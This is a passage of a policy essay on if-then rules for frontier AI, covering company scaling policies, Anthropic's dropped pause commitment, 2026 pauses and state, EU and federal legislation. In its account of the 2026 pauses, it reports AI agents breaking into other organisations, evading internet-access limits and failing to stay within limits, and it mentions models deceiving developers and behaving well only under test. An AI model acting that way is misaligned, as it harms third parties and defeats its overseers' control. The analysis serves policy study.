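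The decision rule also makes other simplifying assumptions. It offers only two options, although a regulator could also order another test, and waiting a month is often sensible if it brings much better information and the model stays safeguarded. It measures lives, lost products and political freedom on a single scale. It also assumes that the response works. If stricter rules would prevent only half the damage, the benefit of acting halves, and the 5% threshold rises to about 9%. If someone counts human extinction as an unlimited loss, the rule calls for action at any probability above zero, and the indicator no longer matters.

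Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the starting point, because they do not think anyone can supply p without comparable past events or a precise model. The objection is strong here, since the result of a 5% rule depends on whose estimate is used if serious people put p anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. Koessler and colleagues are more sympathetic to risk estimates, but they add that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones if the estimates determined whether they could release a model.

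Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation may make catastrophe more likely. If they are right, a trigger that imposes it does harm whether or not the danger is real, and no value of p justifies it. The formula cannot settle whether a response helps, so it applies only to responses that both sides expect to help, such as better security for model weights.

For those responses, it is still useful to work backwards from a threshold, since any threshold implies a view of how bad a missed alarm is compared with a false one. A legislature that refuses to act until its experts think danger more likely than not has treated a missed alarm as no worse than a false one. Few members would defend that view if asked directly, and they can discuss how the two errors compare without first agreeing on a forecast.

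## If-then commitments by AI companies

AI companies have tried conditional rules for AI more fully than anyone else. Since 2023, a dozen of them have published policies built around if-then commitments, in which they promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability. These commitments are mostly voluntary. Each company usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself, and it can rewrite its commitments.

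### From threshold to pause

Karnofsky, who helped develop these commitments, explained them to outsiders in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer tests its models for this ability. If a model has it, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model until it can.

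Training a model to refuse harmful requests and securing its weights are each weak safeguards without the other. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, which means finding a pattern of dialogue that gets it to break its rules. Even if a developer prevented jailbreaks, anyone with the weights could undo that training.

The pause is the burdensome part of the promise. A developer learns what a model can do only by building it, so one that waited for a clear result might already have a model it had promised not to store. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to stop further development when they see warning signs, and to leave a buffer between the test result that prompts action and the real danger. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer, based on how much further the company could scale up a model before it became dangerous, but Anthropic (2026) says in a log of policy changes that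 its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making one without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have the safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it.

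### From one policy to twelve

Karnofsky and METR worked out the idea in 2023 and took it to the companies. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies, and four more joined later.

By December 2025 METR could compare twelve published policies. All twelve describe some form of accountability and explain how the company will update the policy. Nine set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six do both, and Cohere's does neither.

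Anthropic's first year under its policy was also an early sign of how companies treat their own deadlines. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and that seems right. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. It had a decent reason, since rushed teams run worse tests, but a company normally cannot extend a regulator's deadline after missing it.

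### Thresholds that nobody could rule out

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the American government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It reserved ASL-3 for models that could, among other things, significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a weapon of mass destruction. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

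Anthropic had not shown that any model had crossed the threshold. In announcing a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, however. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

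The safeguards changed the product. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the weights harder to steal. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. The work involved many teams with different managers and priorities, including those running the production systems and those handling customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. The teams cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

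He is less positive about security. The policy focused attention on weight theft, perhaps at the expense of many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. People inside Anthropic also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant stopping even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. In May 2025, the month the standard first applied, Anthropic amended it to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but a regulator would probably have asked Anthropic to make it before the deadline.

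OpenAI's first High designations were also precautionary. The company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, without definitive evidence that either had reached the threshold. In each case it applied the safeguards that its framework requires before release.

In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September it said Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so, and two days later it released the model with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

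In most of these cases the companies acted because they could no longer show that a model was safe. This is a sensible way to handle bad tests, because uncertainty leads to more protection. It worked partly because the protection was a small burden. By the formula in the last section, even a small probability of danger justifies a classifier that blocks some harmless biology questions, because a false alarm does little harm. Stopping development for a year does a company much more harm if the alarm is false, so it will want much better evidence first. The company also bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger, so a company that sets its own threshold will tend to set it higher than the public would.

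The next threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in a new version of the policy.

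### How Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that could help an expert-backed team create a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic thinks the industry should be able to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the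 model, and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals on which the company grades itself. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outside experts must review a report if it both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating research and has been redacted by Anthropic so heavily that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions.

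Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a model that can automate research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation under fast progress, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause depended mainly on what Anthropic's model could do under the old policy, but now it also depends on Anthropic's rivals and what Anthropic can find out about them.

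The main reason Anthropic gives is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also thinks some of the old requirements had become impossible for one company to meet. The policy had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, but staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites a RAND study that found security against the most capable of these attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds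 within two years. Becoming that secure in time would have required a pause or something close to it, potentially for years.

A pause might still have been worthwhile if it had persuaded governments to act. Anthropic had hoped crossing a threshold would do this, because it could then show others its evidence and ask them to adopt the same safeguards. But it never had decisive evidence to show, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky expects a long period in which nobody can prove the risk is low or convince a broad audience that it is high. He thinks if one company stopped during that period, most people would see it as raising a false alarm.

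Karnofsky expects people to write more honest risk assessments when a bad result no longer forces a drastic response, and this is his most important argument about how to design triggers. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done Anthropic great damage for little public benefit. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards would be ready, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

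He is probably right about the pressure, and it is a problem for any trigger with serious consequences. Anthropic dealt with it by removing the consequence. A legislature could instead give the measurement to somebody who does not lose money when the trigger fires. A company acting alone could not do that, although Anthropic could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under its policy, outsiders comment on some of its reports and check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but Anthropic makes the threshold decision itself.

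### Whether it broke a promise

Karnofsky maintains that the policy was never as binding as people believed. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead. A company using it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". The second version was broader, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research group GovAI. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

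The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are better than a silent exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

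Many readers had still taken Anthropic's pause commitment as a firm promise, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold them to it. Another said people had made career decisions because of the policy. This commenter argued that everyone expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but few expected it to drop the if-then structure. A third objection was that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

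Critics also quoted Karnofsky's earlier essay on pausing AI, *We're Not Ready*, which said these policies could build a wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good. He replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. He also said he had always hoped for consensus leading to regulation, and had never relied on companies to stop voluntarily. His 2024 primer partly supports this, since it mentions escape clauses, but it also defines an if-then commitment as including delay where necessary.

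In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made these commitments. One commenter thought others had paid too little attention to Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy at first but came to prefer it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not honour. They also value reports that cover internal models. Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk and justifying release anyway will cause less alarm than a pause would. They also fear that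 other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

They make two further criticisms that do not depend on whether Anthropic broke a promise. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. It could also have made modest promises that need no cooperation from rivals, such as minimum spending on the goals in its roadmap or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability. These criticisms seem hard to answer, because neither promise would put Anthropic far behind its competitors.

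Some critics think the approach set the AI safety movement back several years. One commenter guessed that about 60% of the movement's talent and money went into tests and company policies when it could have pressed governments to slow AI down directly. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political support for that. The commitments did give lawmakers a model, and California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But as Karnofsky says, none of these laws comes close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

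### Thresholds that move as models approach

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds several times. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint instead. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not automatically require those safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind would not justify ASL-3. In February 2026 it removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work but kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

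By July the company had revised that definition twice. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, a model now crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. The company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant, because it wants to detect a runaway process rather than a steady trend.

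Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026. The February version covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The new version covers models that can substitute for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This wording is more precise, and Anthropic says it tracks the real danger better. But a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing such a specialist would not cross the new threshold, though it could have crossed the old one.

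The February rewrite also removed references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and suggest that the company no longer thought such attacks were likely to be catastrophic. Seven months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level in that field. Companies that list different dangers will issue different warnings about similar models.

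Each of these changes may have been an improvement. People understand a threat better as it gets closer, and a definition written in 2023 was unlikely to be right. But an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse, since companies offer both when a model is near the threshold, and both usually save them money.

This has led to a proposal for retroactive if-then commitments, in which developers would ask what they would have promised several years ago, before they had products to protect, and then keep that promise. The argument is that a cautious developer in 2020 might have agreed to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, so under the proposal companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place.

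The proposal is a good check on drifting standards, and developers should indeed act when a system looks dangerous, without waiting for proof. But it has serious problems as a rule to follow. Nobody wrote these commitments in 2020, so critics can choose conditions that they already know today's models meet. A cautious person in 2020 might also have set a threshold that later proved harmless to cross, as Anthropic believes it did with self-copying. And a pause that lasts until safety researchers agree might never end. A company could get most of the benefit by continuing to report results against its old thresholds for a year or two after changing them, so that readers could see which obligations the change had let it avoid.

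### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would voluntarily slow down significantly because of a policy like this. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work. The companies' posts, along with reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India, describe five main cases.

| Company and month | What it stopped | What came before |
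|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber tests, and for several weeks some higher-risk training | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
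| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given |

Only the first case followed a capability threshold, and it resembles what an if-then commitment is supposed to produce. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and the company stopped the work that lacked them. The decisions in the other cases followed a model's conduct. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved after a test of whether it obeyed its limits, and the remaining three pauses followed incidents.

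Anthropic spent more than nine months trying to find out whether its models could help make a biological weapon, but it was clear without a randomised trial that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. A policy that treats misconduct in internal tests as a formal trigger could prompt action before a break-in, though it would have to account for models that behave well only because they recognise the test.

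The pauses also weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone, because OpenAI halted valuable work for weeks while its rivals could carry on. But the pauses do not refute Karnofsky, who objected to a binding promise that could have meant pausing for years and accepted that stopping alone might someday be a company's best option. Hacking another company also gives a developer reasons to stop, including legal ones, regardless of its safety policy.

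No rule that outsiders could enforce required these pauses, and the companies also decide when to end them. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it did not say who else would have to agree.

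## Conditional rules in legislation

A statute could hold an AI company to conditions that the company did not write and cannot revise. The common view that almost no legislature has enacted a true if-then rule for AI is accurate for the American states, but less so for the EU. Karnofsky's remark that no current law comes close to requiring a pause is consistent with that view.

### Scope thresholds and triggers

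The number in a frontier AI law is usually a scope threshold, which determines whom the law covers, though people often call it a trigger. A company takes on new duties when it first trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the law may well feel like a trigger to that company. But those duties are the same whether the model is harmless or could shut down a power grid.

When a model from a developer that the law already covers turns out to be dangerous, the law contains a trigger if a stricter duty takes effect or an official gains a power over the model, but not if the developer just goes on publishing the same documents.

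California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. All of them must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

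The framework requirement comes close to a trigger. A large developer has to describe the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of catastrophe, and how it would respond. If it breaks its framework, the state can sue. California therefore enforces if-then commitments, but the companies write them, and the law sets no minimum for either the threshold or the response. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and these provisions would not have prevented that.

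The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies could pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A trigger could have been tied to that kind of event, but lawmakers left the response to their successors. They did write conditional provisions on other subjects. A section on a public computing cluster takes effect only if the state funds it. The state's emergency office may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of California's, but must withdraw that permission, restoring the state duty, if the federal rule stops being equivalent. The law has no similar provision that would add duties if models became more dangerous.

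New York came closer with the version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a rough trigger, since the ban would have applied only once a model became dangerous enough, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether it had. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing with legislators to replace most of it with language modelled on SB 53, a change that removed the ban. American legislatures have thus passed at least two rules of this kind, but neither became law because of opposition from the governor.

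The amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using the same template. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. According to the National Law Review, the audits and the safety frameworks become mandatory in 2028. The auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company that followed a weak framework could still get a good report.

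The state laws also define incidents narrowly. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they apparently injured nobody, so the attack would probably have counted only if it fell under a separate provision on models that deceive their own developers. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the attack but would not have faced stricter rules afterwards.

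The EU's AI Act is a partial exception. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The 10^25 line is a scope threshold, but the European Commission's power to designate models below it works more like a trigger. The Commission considers evidence such as a model's test results and number of users, and designating a model gives its developer new duties.

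The Commission gained a stronger power in August 2026. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can also have a model restricted or withdrawn. This counts as a trigger because it affects developers the law already covers. But the trigger is loose, since no score or event obliges the Commission to act. Developers therefore cannot predict what would make it act, and a worried public cannot insist that the trigger has been met.

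### Who may move the threshold

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Within months of the bill, DeepSeek's training run came in below the cost threshold. Outside estimates put that run at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the compute threshold. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

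A model like that would have fallen below both the compute and cost thresholds. The agency could not have covered it by lowering the compute threshold, because the model would still have cost too little to train. DeepSeek's cost figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so the full cost was higher. Nobody has shown that the model could cause a catastrophe, so missing it might have done no harm. But the thresholds were meant to identify the most capable models, and they would have missed one near the frontier. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill on shutdown powers, also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train.

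An early draft of SB 1047, in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, relied more on capability. It would have let a developer determine, before training, whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", meant for models that could not reasonably turn out to be hazardous. This would have tied the duties more closely to danger, but the developer would have had to predict what a model could do before it existed.

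Legislatures have found several ways to keep their numbers up to date.

| Law or proposal | Main threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | A state agency for compute, the legislature for the dollar figure |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
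| SB 315, Illinois | Same as California | The legislature, with recommendations from the state's emergency agency |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers based on revenue and spending | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

California sensibly requires its advisers to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. They must also align the definitions with federal ones where that serves the law's purpose. But if the legislature ignores their report, the existing threshold stays. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can adopt a new threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law, and the threshold takes effect unless the Parliament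 or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months.

Both arrangements have accountability problems. California leaves the decision to elected politicians, but they can let a threshold become outdated without voting on it. In the EU, the Commission can widen or narrow the law, though its members are not directly elected. Parliament can block a change only with a majority of all its members, the Council can do so only with a qualified majority, and neither can amend it. The EU's method still seems better suited to a fast-moving technology, because somebody has to defend a specific decision. But it works only if the Commission uses it, and the Commission has been slow to do so for the 10^25 threshold.

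The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would also have to set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. These provisions conflict because better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, and only Congress could do that. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

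The sponsors may have been thinking mostly about the opposite problem, a threshold that covers too many models. An analysis on Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and many of those will probably be ordinary by then. An official who could raise or lower the threshold could deal with either problem.

### The trigger that the EU removed

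The Commission did propose one true conditional start date, for a different part of the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications or controlling medical devices, were due to begin in August 2026. But companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to show compliance, and the European standards bodies were late in writing them.

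In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards or other adequate guidance were available. Duties on stand-alone systems would begin six months after a Commission decision confirming this, and duties on AI built into regulated products would begin 12 months after it. If no decision came in time, the duties would begin anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

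The Parliament and the Council kept those two final dates and deleted the condition, and the amended law entered into force in July 2026. Both institutions said they made the change for legal certainty. A company that has to reorganise its hiring software wants to know its deadline, and the Commission's plan could have given it as little as six months' notice. Another objection was that the Commission would have used a vague standard, "adequate support", to decide when a law passed by the Parliament and the Council would begin to apply.

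The legislators gave up very little, because for stand-alone systems the condition could have mattered only if the Commission had issued its decision before June 2027. Any later decision would have produced a start date after the final deadline. A decision in February 2027 would have brought the duties forward by only about four months, after a year or more in which nobody knew the date.

The Omnibus is therefore weaker evidence against triggers than it first appears. The condition depended on whether the paperwork was ready, not on how dangerous AI had become. The duties also fall on thousands of companies, many of which do not follow EU policy closely. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would bind perhaps a dozen developers, who would see their own test results before anyone else. They would need less warning, especially if the law required them to prepare a response in advance.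 Fixed dates have a weakness too, as the original deadline showed. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or pass another delay.

### What American courts allow

Under the United States Constitution, only Congress may make federal law. A conditional law, which takes effect when an official makes a finding, therefore raises the question of whether that official is legislating. The Supreme Court has mostly ruled in favour of such laws for over two centuries.

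The first case, *The Brig Aurora* (1813), was about trade with Britain and France, which were both interfering with American shipping. A law restricting that trade had expired. In 1810 Congress provided that if one country stopped interfering and the other did not follow within three months, the restrictions would revive against that other country. The president would announce whether the condition had been met. When officials seized the *Aurora*'s cargo, its owner argued that Congress had given its power to the president. The Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally.

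*Field v. Clark* (1892) upheld a tariff law that required more judgement. The president had to end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from any country whose own tariffs he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Court treated this as finding a fact, although people can disagree about what is unreasonable. *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) concerned a tariff law that let the president raise or lower duties to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad. The Court accepted that officials may exercise some discretion as long as Congress gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

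A trigger tied to a measured capability would fit easily within these cases. Under the hypothetical law on network break-ins, for example, officials would only determine how many tasks a model can complete, and Congress would already have set the consequence. A power that depends on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" gives officials much more discretion and would rely on *Hampton*.

The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for delegating too much to the executive since 1935, but some justices want a stricter test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Neil Gorsuch and two other dissenting justices wanted to abandon the way courts now apply the intelligible-principle test. The Court kept the existing test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Even Gorsuch accepted in his *Gundy* dissent, citing *The Brig Aurora*, that Congress may make a rule depend on facts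 that the executive finds. A precise trigger should therefore survive even if the dissenters eventually win, but a vague one might not.

In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also allowed a private company to calculate figures for a federal agency, because the agency kept control of the decision. Congress could probably rely on tests by a group like METR in the same way, if an official had to review the result before any duty took effect. A law that took effect automatically when a private group published a certain number would be easier to challenge.

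A separate line of cases makes it harder for an agency to read a trigger into an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic importance. In February 2026 it held that a law on economic emergencies did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. An administration that wanted to restrict a dangerous model would have a much stronger legal basis if Congress had already written the condition and the response into law. These limits apply to Congress and federal agencies, while state legislatures are bound by their own constitutions.

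### Washington in 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, days after cancelling a similar one as too burdensome. The order gave agencies two months to develop a classified way of measuring cyber capabilities, which would determine which models counted as "covered". Developers of covered models could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, compared with up to 90 days in the cancelled version. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

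Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that the scheme is voluntary only in name, since companies with relevant models would be unwise to refuse. He may be right about the pressure, but a company that refused would not be breaking any law.

The order is closer to a real trigger than any of the state laws in one respect, because it uses a dangerous capability to decide which models the government should examine. However, the threshold is secret. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in Mowshowitz's post that most employees of AI companies lack security clearance, so the researchers training a model may not know whether the order covers it. There is some case for keeping test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass or fail them. A secret threshold is harder to defend, because people who disagree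 about AI can hardly accept a condition in advance without knowing what it is.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy lawyer, notes that the government also has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The order concerns release to outsiders, but in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten observes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

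Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed provision would have blocked some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act.

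That bill has three tiers of developer. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents. If it has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it needs a safety framework and a yearly audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The middle tier would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which could escape the heaviest duties in California. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

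Most of these conditions are scope thresholds, but the bill also contains a true trigger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who reaches that conclusion would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's power applies to developers that the bill already regulates. The threshold is weak because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one and names no test result or event that would determine whether a model presents such a risk.

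The auditors' work is also partly conditional. Safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a firm applying for an audit licence must explain how it would prescribe corrections if the safeguards fall short. This is closer to Karnofsky's original idea than the state laws are, because someone outside the company would judge whether the safeguards match the risk. But two competent auditors could weigh the same model's benefits quite differently.

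Other proposals are based on capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Act would ban the release of a superintelligence, which it defines by abilities such as accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. The ban is an if-then rule because it applies only once a model has those abilities. But OpenAI's agents had arguably shown two months before the bill was introduced that they could get into secured systems, so the ban could cover existing models if a model has to meet only some of the criteria.

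The same bill would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. This reverses the usual compromise, because the strict rule comes first and an event relaxes it. A hedger would welcome that order, but a sceptic would find little of a trigger's usual appeal in the bill, because he would have to accept the full burden at the start and trust Congress to create the agency.

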